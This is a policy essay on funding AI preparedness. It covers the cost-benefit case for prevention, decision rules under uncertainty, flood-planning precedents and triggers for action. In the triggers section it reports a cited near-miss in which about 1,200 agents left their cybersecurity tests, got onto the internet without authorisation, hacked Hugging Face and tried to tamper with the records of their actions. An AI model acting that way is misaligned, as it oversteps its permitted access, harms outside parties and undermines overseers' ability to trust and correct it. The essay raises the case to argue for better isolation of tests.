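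Raieste and colleagues would rely more on official honesty, with governments publishing the facts about an incident before an attacker can distort them. This costs little, but it requires officials to admit failures early, and it works only if the public already trusts them.

### Does prevention pay?

Bengio and colleagues judge efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Their examples of resilience measures come from risks that did not involve AI. Funding for new research has also been small. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting society, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Governments have since begun to spend more. The British Chancellor announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan,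 2026).

Supporters of prevention often cite evidence from natural disasters. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, estimated that federal grants for disaster mitigation save $6 for every dollar spent. The figure was about $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. It estimated that adopting modern building codes saves $11 per dollar. The savings include avoided deaths, injuries, repairs and lost business.

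Some of this reasoning applies to AI. Building codes pay off partly because it is cheaper to strengthen a house during construction than afterwards, which supports building fallbacks into AI-run infrastructure early. The estimates are also a reasonable guide to the kind of benefit to expect from measures against familiar losses, such as offline backups against ordinary ransomware.

The ratio of savings to spending does not carry over to AI-driven attacks, because it depends on how often the disaster happens. Suppose a hospital group spends £2 million on backups that would cut the damage of a major attack from £40 million to £20 million. If the chance of such an attack during the life of the backups is 60%, the expected saving is £12 million, or £6 per pound spent. If the chance is 5%, the expected saving is £1 million, or 50p per pound. Planners don't have the records of AI-driven attacks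 they would need to choose between these probabilities.

Unlike earthquakes, attackers adapt. Criminals who find one hospital well defended may move on to another, in which case the country saves less than the first hospital does. Fixing shared software can instead spread the benefit, as when a single repair to PHP protected websites all over the world. A cyber defence may also need replacing after a few months of AI progress, whereas houses and flood walls last for decades.

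Even for natural disasters, the estimates are limited because they rely heavily on models of damage that did not happen. Federal grant programmes also generally require applicants to show that a project's benefits will exceed its costs, so the average describes projects that had already passed a cost-benefit test. A finance ministry that applied the $6 figure to an untested detection tool would be assuming that the tool's benefits exceed its costs when it still needed to find that out.

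### The case against relying on adaptation

Defence may fall further behind attack. In cybersecurity, Raieste and colleagues explain, an attacker needs only one way in and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, while defenders have to cover every route and could cut off a hospital by responding to a false alarm. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation had already fallen from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

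Defenders often have the advantage of using the best models first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the most capable open-weight model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building on this kind of advantage by developing AI systems that specialise in defence.

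A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time. The secret work on PHP took about ten weeks, which would use up more than half of a four-month lead before anyone installed the fix. Browsers and modern cloud services can update quickly enough, but medical devices and industrial controllers often can't. Hospitals and factories would do better to isolate that equipment and prepare to work without it.

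New defences can also make a country dependent on them. Raieste and colleagues recommend that a country rely on a small set of heavily protected services for identity, signatures and official records. They accept that these services would become the country's most valuable target. To reduce the risk, they propose dividing the services into separate parts, auditing them and rehearsing alternatives, which is sensible but expensive.

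Searching government code with AI raises a similar problem, because the models belong to private companies, many of them foreign. The first British pilot limited the risk by using code that was already public, but the plan to search private code removes that protection. The pilot also found that many models performed about equally well when teams organised the work properly, so losing one supplier would matter less to a government that can switch between several.

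The most political objection is that adaptation gives AI companies an excuse to release risky models. A developer could argue that a model is safe to release because hospitals have backups and DNA suppliers screen their orders. Taxpayers would then be paying for defences that let the developer take risks. Bernardi and colleagues reply that adaptation should complement controls on AI, and the British government takes the same position. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced the extra cyber defences, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control.

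This reply does not fully answer the objection, because Bernardi and colleagues themselves argue that adaptation could make wider release acceptable, giving society more of the benefits of open-weight models with less of the harm. Gandhi and colleagues suggest stricter safeguards for countries with weak defences, but by the same reasoning a company could relax its safeguards where defences look strong. That would be reasonable if the defences had been shown to work. While most remain untested, a regulator should ask for evidence that a particular defence works against a particular model before accepting it as a reason to release that model.

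## Dividing a budget when the probabilities are unknown

A finance ministry that accepts the case for adaptation still has to decide how much money to give each measure. The standard method multiplies each possible loss by its probability, but nobody can yet defend a single set of probabilities for harm from advanced AI. Some other decision rules need no probabilities. They can lead to different choices, which is easiest to see by applying them to the same numbers.

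In an invented example, a ministry has £1 billion and three options. It can wait, pay for general cyber hardening (such as faster patching, tested backups and the replacement of old systems), or set up a specialist emergency service that helps organisations contain and recover from AI-driven attacks. The ministry considers three futures: AI-assisted attacks spread slowly, they spread fast, or a severe incident disables several essential services at once. The table gives the country's total loss in £ billion, including the £1 billion if the ministry spends it.

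| Option | Slow spread | Fast spread | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| General cyber hardening | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Specialist emergency service | 1 | 5 | 6 |

### Three rules for choosing

The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the ministry gives slow spread a probability of 60%, fast spread 30% and a severe incident 10%, the expected loss with hardening is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or £2.4 billion. This is the lowest expected loss of the three options, so hardening is the best choice by this measure.

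A very cautious ministry could ignore the probabilities and compare only the worst outcomes. The country could lose up to £12 billion with hardening but at most £6 billion with the specialist service, so the ministry would choose the service.

The last rule uses regret, the extra loss from not having chosen the best option for the future that occurs. In a severe incident, a ministry that had chosen hardening would lose £12 billion when it could have lost £6 billion, so its regret would be £6 billion. The ministry works out the regret for every option in every future, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. That is again the specialist service, whose largest regret is £3 billion, which occurs if attacks spread fast.

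| Option | Expected loss | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.8 | 20 | 14 |
| General cyber hardening | 2.4 | 12 | 6 |
| Specialist emergency service | 2.7 | 6 | 3 |

Waiting comes last under all three rules, so the ministry can reject it without agreeing on a rule. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most of the decision rules gave nearly the same ranking, so a government in that position could act before deciding how much risk to accept. Here the ministry still has to choose between hardening and the specialist service, and the choice depends on how likely a severe incident is.

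### How precise the probabilities have to be

Keep the probability of slow spread at 60% and call the probability of a severe incident *p*. Fast spread then has a probability of 0.4 − *p*, and the expected losses in £ billion are:

- hardening: 0.6 × 1 + (0.4 − *p*) × 2 + 12*p* = 1.4 + 10*p*
- specialist service: 0.6 × 1 + (0.4 − *p*) × 5 + 6*p* = 2.6 + *p*

The two expected losses are equal when 9*p* = 1.2, which makes *p* about 13%. Below that, hardening has the lower expected loss, and above it the specialist service does. The ministry therefore only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below 13%. If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 10%, they disagree a hundredfold but should both recommend hardening. A third adviser who said 20% would give the ministry a reason to hesitate.

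The 13% figure applies only if the probability of slow spread is 60%. Hardening loses £3 billion less than the specialist service if attacks spread fast, but £6 billion more in a severe incident, so the service has the lower expected loss whenever a severe incident is more than half as likely as fast spread. The probability of slow spread does not affect this comparison, because both measures cost £1 billion and prevent nothing if attacks spread slowly.

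If fast spread is three times as likely as a severe incident, as in the original figures, waiting has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of slow spread exceeds about 83%. Officials who disagree about whether that probability is 40% or 70% don't need to settle the question for this decision, because both estimates are below the threshold.

### Splitting the money

The ministry could also split the money between the two measures. Suppose a third goes to hardening and the rest to the specialist service, and each measure's benefits are proportional to its funding. The losses in the three futures would be £1 billion, £4 billion and £8 billion. The maximum regret would be £2 billion, lower than for either measure alone.

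But the expected loss would be £2.6 billion, compared with £2.4 billion for hardening alone. When benefits are proportional to spending, putting all the money into one measure gives the lowest expected loss, unless two measures tie. A ministry that wants to limit regret will usually spread its money instead.

In practice, benefits are rarely proportional to spending. An up-to-date list of the software that public services use may do more good than the last few million pounds spent on replacing old machines. Diminishing returns like these would favour a split even under the expected-loss rule. An emergency service is different because, with half the funding, it may have too few staff to answer a call at night. The ministry should find out the smallest size at which the service would work before it divides the budget.

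### When research is worth more than protection

Before choosing, the ministry could pay for research into which future is coming. Perfect information would let it wait if attacks would spread slowly, choose hardening if they would spread fast, and choose the specialist service if a severe incident was coming. At the original probabilities, its expected loss would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6, or £1.2 billion. Without the information, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is £2.4 billion. The difference, £1.2 billion, is the value of perfect information, and no research into these three futures could be worth more than that.

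Real research is imperfect. A test programme might, for example, warn of 80% of severe incidents and give a false warning in 10% of the cases where none is coming. The ministry would choose the specialist service after a warning and hardening otherwise. Its expected loss would fall to about £2.01 billion, so the programme would be worth about £390 million, a third of the value of perfect information.

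Research also takes time. If the ministry postpones all spending until the test programme produces results, it will be unprotected against any attack that comes first. Even if the programme were free, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of the results arriving too late were below about 22%, or 46% if they gave perfect information. AI models improve from month to month, so a three-year study could easily finish too late to be useful.

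Research is worth more than protection when protection would probably go to waste but the ministry can't be sure. At the 83% threshold for slow spread, hardening immediately is no better on average than waiting. Perfect information would still be worth about £1.1 billion, because the ministry would then know whether this was one of the unusual cases that needed protection. Research is worth nothing if every plausible result would lead to the same decision.

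A ministry also risks paying for research that never produces the knowledge it needs. In 2004, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the largest dams on the Colorado River, began investing heavily in better predictions of the river's flow. More than two decades later, its predictions had improved only a little, according to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). A ministry can reduce this risk by starting with the hardening measures it would want in any case and funding the research alongside them.

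### Where measured gaps enter the table

Measurements of vulnerability and capacity help to estimate the losses in the table. Suppose the £6 billion loss from waiting, if attacks spread fast, comes from 10,000 attempted attacks, of which 30% succeed and do £2 million of damage each. The success rate reflects the country's vulnerability. The damage per attack depends largely on its coping capacity, since an organisation that recovers sooner loses less.

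Hardening reduces the success rate to 5%. Five hundred attacks then succeed and do £1 billion of damage, and the cost of the programme brings the total loss to the £2 billion in the table. The specialist service doesn't prevent any break-ins, but it speeds up recovery and reduces the damage from each by a third. The damage falls to £4 billion, and the cost of the service brings the total loss to £5 billion.

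The table would be different for a better-defended country. If only 10% of attempts succeeded before hardening, waiting and hardening would each cost £2 billion in total when attacks spread fast, so hardening would only break even. The same programme can therefore be a good investment in one country and a poor one in another, even if both face the same attackers.

An index score cannot be used directly in this calculation. If a country scores 43 out of 100 for resilience, nobody can tell from that how many attacks would succeed. Officials would do better to use measurements such as the share of simulated attacks that succeed or the days a hospital takes to restore its records. They should also include the uncertainty in those measurements in the calculation. If the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the loss from waiting is between £4 billion and £8 billion.

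Spending on a smaller measured gap can prevent more damage than spending on the largest one. Suppose small firms are 40 points below a security target and hospitals are 10 points below it, and £100 million would raise either group by 10 points. If each point prevents £5 million of expected damage among small firms and £30 million in hospitals, the money would prevent £50 million of expected damage if spent on the firms and £300 million if spent on the hospitals.

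The return on spending depends on how many points each pound buys and how much damage each point prevents. The size of the gap only limits how much improvement is possible. DNA screening could therefore be a better investment for Australia than hospital beds, even though the measured gap in beds is large.

### Robust Decision Making

Three futures are too few to cover what might happen. Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions. A robust plan performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

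For the ministry, the method would work roughly like this:

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials agree on their goal, for example keeping total losses below £8 billion, and list their options and what they don't know.
2. **Run many futures.** Analysts build a model and simulate each plan in thousands of futures, varying the number of attacks, the success rate, the recovery time and how many services fail together.
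3. **Find where the plan fails.** They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. They might find that hardening usually misses the goal when four or more services fail together and recovery takes over two weeks.
4. **Revise the plan and repeat.** Officials might keep most of the hardening but add a small team that can restore shared services. Analysts then run the new plan through the same futures and look for new weaknesses.

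Officials discuss probabilities late in the process, if at all. By then they can ask a fairly specific question, such as whether four services are likely enough to fail together to justify paying for the extra team. They can also plan to change course if they see agreed warning signs.

The main difficulty for AI is that nobody can simulate how AI-assisted attacks spread through an economy as well as water planners can simulate rivers and reservoirs. Running a poor model thousands of times would only make the analysis look rigorous. To reduce the risk of being misled, analysts can use several models with different assumptions and give most weight to the failures that appear in all of them.

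### The method on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western United States and Mexico. In a study published in 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used Robust Decision Making to see how well the river's management would work in a drier climate. They tested it in 23,508 futures with different river flows, demand and operating rules.

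The three downstream states proved vulnerable when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Analysts then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, water recycling and conservation. In the simulations, managers added measures only when reservoirs or river flows fell below set levels.

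In futures where the water supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead, one of the two main reservoirs, cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The states then developed the measures with the least regret. In many of the driest futures, however, no package was enough. Later analysis suggested that the region would need more drastic measures, such as water markets, if the chance of a severe decline in supply was above about 30%. This threshold is the same kind as the ministry's 13%.

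The Bureau of Reclamation used a related approach for its new operating plan for Lake Mead and Lake Powell. It tested six alternatives in 400 futures without assigning probabilities to the futures. The bureau measured each alternative's robustness, meaning how often it met its goals, and identified its vulnerability, meaning the river flows in which it was likely to fail (*Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026). No alternative could be best at keeping the reservoirs full, avoiding cuts to water deliveries and generating electricity all at once. In the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

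The states failed to agree on a long-term plan after four years of talks, so the government adopted a ten-year framework and expects to issue new operating rules about every two years. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the downstream states, compared with at most 0.6 million if the government took no new action. The interior secretary signed the decision in August 2026, a few weeks after both reservoirs reached record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

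The 2012 study correctly identified the danger. The river's flow averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year in the ten years to 2025, less than in the drought the analysts had warned about. But the warning did not lead to enough action to stop the reservoirs from falling, and nobody can rerun the period without the study to see how much it helped. An AI ministry should expect similar limits, because showing where a plan will fail does not ensure that anyone will agree to pay for a better one.

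### Objections to choosing without probabilities

#### The results depend on what planners list

The specialist service had the smallest maximum regret largely because the list of futures included a severe incident. Without that future, hardening would have the smallest. Adding a future can also reverse the result. In a long wave of small attacks, for example, the country might lose £3 billion with hardening and £10 billion with the specialist service. The service's maximum regret would then rise to £7 billion, above hardening's £6 billion.

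Adding an option can change the regret of the other plans, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose an insurer offers to cover all the damage from a severe incident for a premium of £4 billion. With this insurance, the country would lose £4 billion if attacks spread slowly, £10 billion if they spread fast and £4 billion in a severe incident. The insurance would not be the best choice under any of the three rules. But its low loss in a severe incident would raise the maximum regret of the one-third split from £2 billion to £4 billion, while that of the specialist service alone would stay at £3 billion. A ministry comparing those two plans by maximum regret would therefore switch from the split to the specialist service, even though it would refuse the insurance.

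The Colorado plan drew similar criticism. One alternative in the draft capped cuts at 2.1 million acre-feet. Udall, a river expert quoted by Sentinel Colorado, argued that the alternative did badly mainly because of this cap, and that with a cap of 3 or 4 million acre-feet it would perform much like two of the others. Other critics said the draft's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity climate change could bring, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026).

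Testing more futures does not remove the problem. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, a study of the same river basin, warns that analysts who avoid probabilities still make assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors vary independently. These assumptions can change which policy looks most robust. In the ministry's model, treating hospital failures as independent would make simultaneous failures look rare, even if the hospitals shared a supplier.

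The best reply is to publish the lists and let opponents add their own futures and options. If the same plan still does well, the ministry can be more confident in it. Expected loss has part of the same weakness, because an unlisted future effectively gets a probability of zero.

#### Worst-case rules can absorb any budget

A planner can always imagine a worse catastrophe. Suppose an official adds one in which the country loses £500 billion under every existing option, and proposes a £100 billion programme that would reduce the damage to £390 billion. Including the cost of the programme, the total loss would fall to £490 billion. A ministry that followed the worst-case rule would have to buy the programme, even if the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

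The regret rule gives some protection because it counts wasted money as well as damage. Skipping the programme would cost the country £10 billion more than necessary in a catastrophe, but buying it would cost at least £100 billion more than necessary in every other future, so the ministry would not buy it. But if the programme could reduce the damage to £200 billion, the regret from skipping it would be £200 billion, and the ministry would buy it under this rule too, however unlikely the catastrophe.

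So neither rule should set the size of a budget. A government can first decide how much to spend and then use the rules to choose what to buy, as in the £1 billion example. For extreme dangers, it also needs an estimate of the probability that is at least good enough to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million.

#### Refusing probabilities throws away information

Suppose good evidence showed that the chance of a severe incident was only 1%, with slow spread still at 60%. The expected loss would be £1.5 billion with hardening and about £2.6 billion with the specialist service. A government using the worst-case or regret rule would still choose the service, because neither rule uses the new evidence. That choice would cost the country an extra £1.1 billion on average.

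The Bureau of Reclamation argues that bad probabilities can be worse than none. It says its earlier risk projections did not convey the real danger to the reservoirs and contributed to inadequate protection against the drought. That is a good reason not to rely on a single forecast, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence about which outcomes are more likely.

A ministry can avoid both mistakes by using a range of probabilities, which reflects the available evidence without overstating its precision. If every credible estimate for a severe incident is below 13%, it should choose hardening. If the estimates fall on both sides of 13%, it can compare options by regret to limit the damage from being wrong, or pay for research that might narrow the range.

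### What British appraisal guidance allows

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which sets out how British departments should compare the costs and benefits of public spending, already permits much of this. It allows them to calculate expected values, but warns that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It also tells them to consider rare, extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic, which ordinary ranges often miss.

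Departments must also calculate "switching values" for their preferred option, meaning how far a key assumption would have to change before the option stopped being good value. The 13% is one switching value. Another is a £3 billion loss when attacks spread fast despite hardening, compared with the £2 billion assumed in the plan. If the loss were higher than £3 billion, the specialist service would have the lower expected loss even at the original probabilities. This second value could be more useful, because a pilot can test how well hardening works but can't measure the chance of a severe incident.

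The Treasury expects such estimates to be too optimistic. It requires departments to raise their forecast costs and lower their forecast benefits, preferably based on their errors on similar projects. New AI defences have no such record, so the corrections will be rough.

Discounting, which gives less weight to later losses, has a smaller effect. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, £20 billion of damage in year five counts as £16.8 billion today. If a severe incident came in year five and ordinary attacks came immediately, the 13% threshold would rise only to about 15%.

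For projects that are hard to reverse, the Green Book suggests real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. For example, the ministry could rent space for a small emergency team, with an option to expand, instead of building a large centre straight away. The Treasury cautions that this method usually needs probabilities too, and can give results "spurious accuracy". The Green Book's section on advanced methods does not mention regret or worst-case rules, but it does recommend testing a proposal in several scenarios. Elsewhere, the Green Book says decision-makers should consider how much risk they will accept. A department could reasonably present a regret table as part of that work.

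Departments may also choose an option that looks worse on the measured figures. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) states that a proposal whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs is not automatically poor value. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) adds that simple ratios cannot always capture decisions with uncertain, long-term effects. For instance, national security generally has no price in an appraisal. At the original probabilities, the specialist service has an expected loss £300 million higher than hardening, so a minister who preferred the service would have to argue that the benefits missing from the table were worth at least that much.

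This freedom makes it easier for departments to justify projects they already want, so they should not also choose the scenarios the Treasury uses to judge those projects. For climate change, departments have to consider at least two standard scenarios, 2°C and 4°C of warming, for any project that runs to 2040 or beyond. The Treasury could require standard AI scenarios in the same way, perhaps starting from the Government Office for Science's five possible worlds for 2030.

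The Green Book is less helpful for setting the overall budget for AI preparedness. It tells departments to use benefit-cost ratios and similar measures only to compare options with the same objective. Officials can use these measures to choose between hardening and an emergency service, but ministers have to decide whether either should get money ahead of a flood barrier.

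## Setting triggers for action on uncertain evidence

Ministers can pay for some measures now and agree in advance what would make them pay for others. The decision rules above are for choosing a plan once, whereas an adaptive plan sets out how it may later change. Each change depends on a trigger, an observation that officials have agreed will lead to a specified action. This is a practical way to handle the evidence dilemma, and flood planners have long experience of it.

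### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier and about 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes from storm tides. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the rest of the century. Its scenarios for the rise in water levels by 2100 eventually ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 metres, so a single design could easily have been much too small or much too expensive.

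Valente and Pinho (2025), in *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*, describe how the agency dealt with this. Planners worked out how far the water could rise before each defence stopped being good enough, whatever the date. They then looked for a measure that could take over at that level, and for another to follow it. A sequence of this kind is called a pathway. One of the early pathways went like this:

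- at 20 cm of rise, raise small defences;
- at 60 cm, turn the Thames Barrier's gates further so that they stand higher, and restore some older defences;
- at 90 cm, improve the Barrier and raise the defences downstream.

Other pathways led to larger works, and the agency could switch between pathways if the sea rose faster than expected. Because the thresholds were water levels, planners could agree on a sequence of measures without agreeing on a forecast. They needed the forecast only to estimate when the water would reach each threshold. They then set the decision date by subtracting the time needed to plan and build the next measure.

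The government approved the plan in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), officials monitor ten indicators, review them every five years and update the plan every ten. Sea level and river flow describe the hazard, and the number of people and properties describes exposure. Another indicator is how often the Barrier closes. The agency wants it to close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. By early 2021 it had closed almost 200 times in nearly 40 years.

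The first review, in 2016, changed none of the dates. The sea had been rising by about 4.5 mm a year, slightly faster than projected, but the Environment Agency judged this within the range the plan allowed for. The Barrier had closed unusually often in the winter of 2013–14, after record rainfall, but the agency decided that one winter could not establish a trend. It also found that it had no data on waves.

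The 2023 update went further, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or improved Barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Time to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The Barrier's final deadline did not move, but the agency now allows 30 years between the decision and the opening instead of 20. The downstream defences are still due by 2040, so planning for them has to begin between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035. Much of what the agency learned in ten years was about how long its own work takes. The 2012 plan favoured two options for the Barrier, but a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were closer than planners had thought,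 so the agency will keep them all open until it decides.

The agency kept its options open by earmarking land for future defences, but this limits what developers can build there. For AI, keeping options open might mean drafting emergency powers or signing contracts with data centres years before anyone needs them.

The method works best for gradual trends such as sea-level rise, according to *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017), which draws on experience with the Thames plan and its Dutch counterpart. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that the effect of climate change could take three or four decades to show up in the data. A trigger that counted severe AI incidents would have the same problem, because there are so few of them.

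Dutch planners also had to suspend work on triggers for freshwater shortages because the policy goals were too imprecise to show when a measure would stop being sufficient. "Keep hospitals resilient" would be too vague for the same reason, but "restore patient records within three days" would work. Some measures need no trigger because they can be adjusted gradually. The Dutch protect their coast by adding sand offshore, and they can change the amount each year as the sea rises. A ministry could similarly adjust the size of a software-patching team.

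It is too early to say whether adaptive plans produce better results than fixed ones. An official Dutch evaluation in 2016 found it too early to judge the country's own programme, and London has yet to make its biggest decision. Plans for AI would have to follow a faster timetable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

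### What an alarm is worth

Most indicators of AI risk are noisier than sea level, which is fairly easy to measure, so a ministry has to judge whether an alarm justifies spending money.

In an invented example, a hazard has a 10% chance of arriving within a year. An indicator catches 80% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of the others. Over 1,000 such years, the results would look like this:

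| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard arrives | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hazard | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The hazard occurs in 80 of the 260 years with an alarm, so an alarm raises the chance of the hazard from 10% to 31%. It occurs in 20 of the 740 years without one, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to under 3%.

Suppose preparing costs £200 million and averts £1 billion of damage if the hazard arrives. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of the hazard is above 20% (200 ÷ 1,000). The ministry should therefore prepare only after an alarm. On average this costs £52 million a year and averts £80 million of damage, so the indicator is worth £28 million a year, minus the cost of running it.

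Officials don't have to agree on the initial estimate of 10%. With this indicator, an alarm raises the estimate above 20% for anyone who started above about 6%, and no alarm leaves it below 20% for anyone who started below 50%. Two advisers who start at 8% and 45% can therefore follow the same trigger.

Officials do need a reasonable estimate of the indicator's accuracy, particularly its rate of false alarms. If that rate were 40%, an alarm would raise the chance to only 18%, and the ministry should ignore it. Officials can estimate the rate by checking how often the indicator goes off in quiet periods. The share of true cases it catches is harder to estimate because there have been so few.

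The calculation also depends on the ministry having time to prepare after the alarm. If half of all hazards arrived before the work was finished, preparing would avert only £500 million on average. The ministry should then act only if the probability is above 40%, so the 31% alarm would no longer be enough.

### Lead time and the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* introduces it as the time society has to build resilience against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

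The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026. On a broader index of capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of the year. A planner should use the figure for the hazard in question. The buffer could end early if someone stole a closed model, and it can begin before officials notice because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

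Suppose a ministry's programme to isolate vulnerable hospital equipment takes 18 months. If the ministry starts when a closed model first shows the dangerous capability, it will finish about a year late, because open-weight models will catch up in six or seven months. To finish in time, it would have to start about a year before any model had the capability, so the trigger must be a forecast or a weaker capability that usually appears first.

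One possible trigger is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 on research-like tasks. Suppose officials are worried about a model that can do 40 hours of an expert hacker's work, and hacking ability follows the same trend. Models would pass 13 hours a little under a year earlier, so 13 hours would be a sensible trigger.

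If progress sped up so that the length doubled every three and a half months, the 13-hour trigger would give less than six months' warning, and the ministry would need to start at about four hours instead. A trigger based on an old trend gives the least warning when progress is fastest, so officials need to recalculate it whenever the trend changes.

The other solution is to shorten the lead time. If the first 12 of the 18 months are for surveying equipment, designing the new networks and negotiating contracts, the ministry can do that work now at fairly low cost. Only six months of work would then remain, so a trigger at first appearance would be just early enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments take this approach to a sudden acceleration in AI, preparing measures in advance and activating them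 as evidence emerges.

For some defences, the buffer has already run out. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can read the fixes because the developers publish the code first. It is too late to set a trigger for this capability, but browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

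### Which trigger suits which policy

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should base security measures on what models can do, and economic measures on observed effects. Actual incidents and the spread of models are two more kinds of trigger, making four in all.

| Trigger | Example | Warning time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | An agent completes a 13-hour hacking task | Longest | Defences that take a long time to build; safeguards before release |
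| Spread | An open-weight model matches that result | Short | Shorter patching deadlines; public warnings |
| Incidents | An agent breaks into an outside network | Little or none | Emergency response; rules against that kind of failure |
| Economic data | Hiring falls in exposed occupations | None, since the harm has begun | Aid for workers |

Only model tests can provide evidence early enough to trigger a defence that is slow to put in place, but they are also the easiest evidence to distort. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. The leading models' scores then bunched so closely together that the exam was of little use for comparing them. Meta once entered a public ranking with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released. Officials should therefore use several tests,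 keep some of the questions secret and expect to replace the tests every couple of years.

An AI model's good performance on a test doesn't prove that criminals can do more damage with it, because they still face practical obstacles. Test results are therefore a better reason to start a defence that would be useful anyway than to ban a product.

The spread of a capability matters most for policies that rely on developers to control access to it. When an open-weight model gains the same capability, a regulator could shorten the deadline for hospitals to install critical patches from, say, two weeks to two days. This only works if hospitals have already bought the tools to patch that quickly.

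Incidents convince the public more than test scores do, but waiting for a disaster means acting too late, so near-misses are more useful triggers. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents went beyond their assigned cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. A trigger based only on deaths or large financial losses would probably not have been met, but one that counted any unauthorised break-in by an agent could have set off a review of how companies isolate their tests.

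### Worker aid that starts automatically

Economic data arrive late, but aid can still do some good after a person has lost a job. Governments can therefore reasonably wait for evidence before paying, provided the payment system already exists. Sarma and colleagues point out that it takes years of legislation and administration to set aside money for unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. They also doubt that retraining would be enough after a sudden, widespread loss of office jobs.

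The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes set levels. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Such rules are designed for recessions and could miss a shock to a few occupations. If one in ten of the 6.1 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and have low capacity to adapt lost their jobs, and nothing else changed, the national rate would rise by about 0.4 points, less than the half point Sahm's rule requires.

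A trigger for AI could instead compare occupations. For example, a government could start subsidising the hiring of young people when their employment in occupations exposed to AI falls 15% behind their employment in other occupations. In the American payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed, the gap reached 15% in mid-2025 and 19% a year later, so the subsidy would already have begun. Payments could grow with the gap and stop when it closed, so that a small revision to the data would not switch the whole programme on or off.

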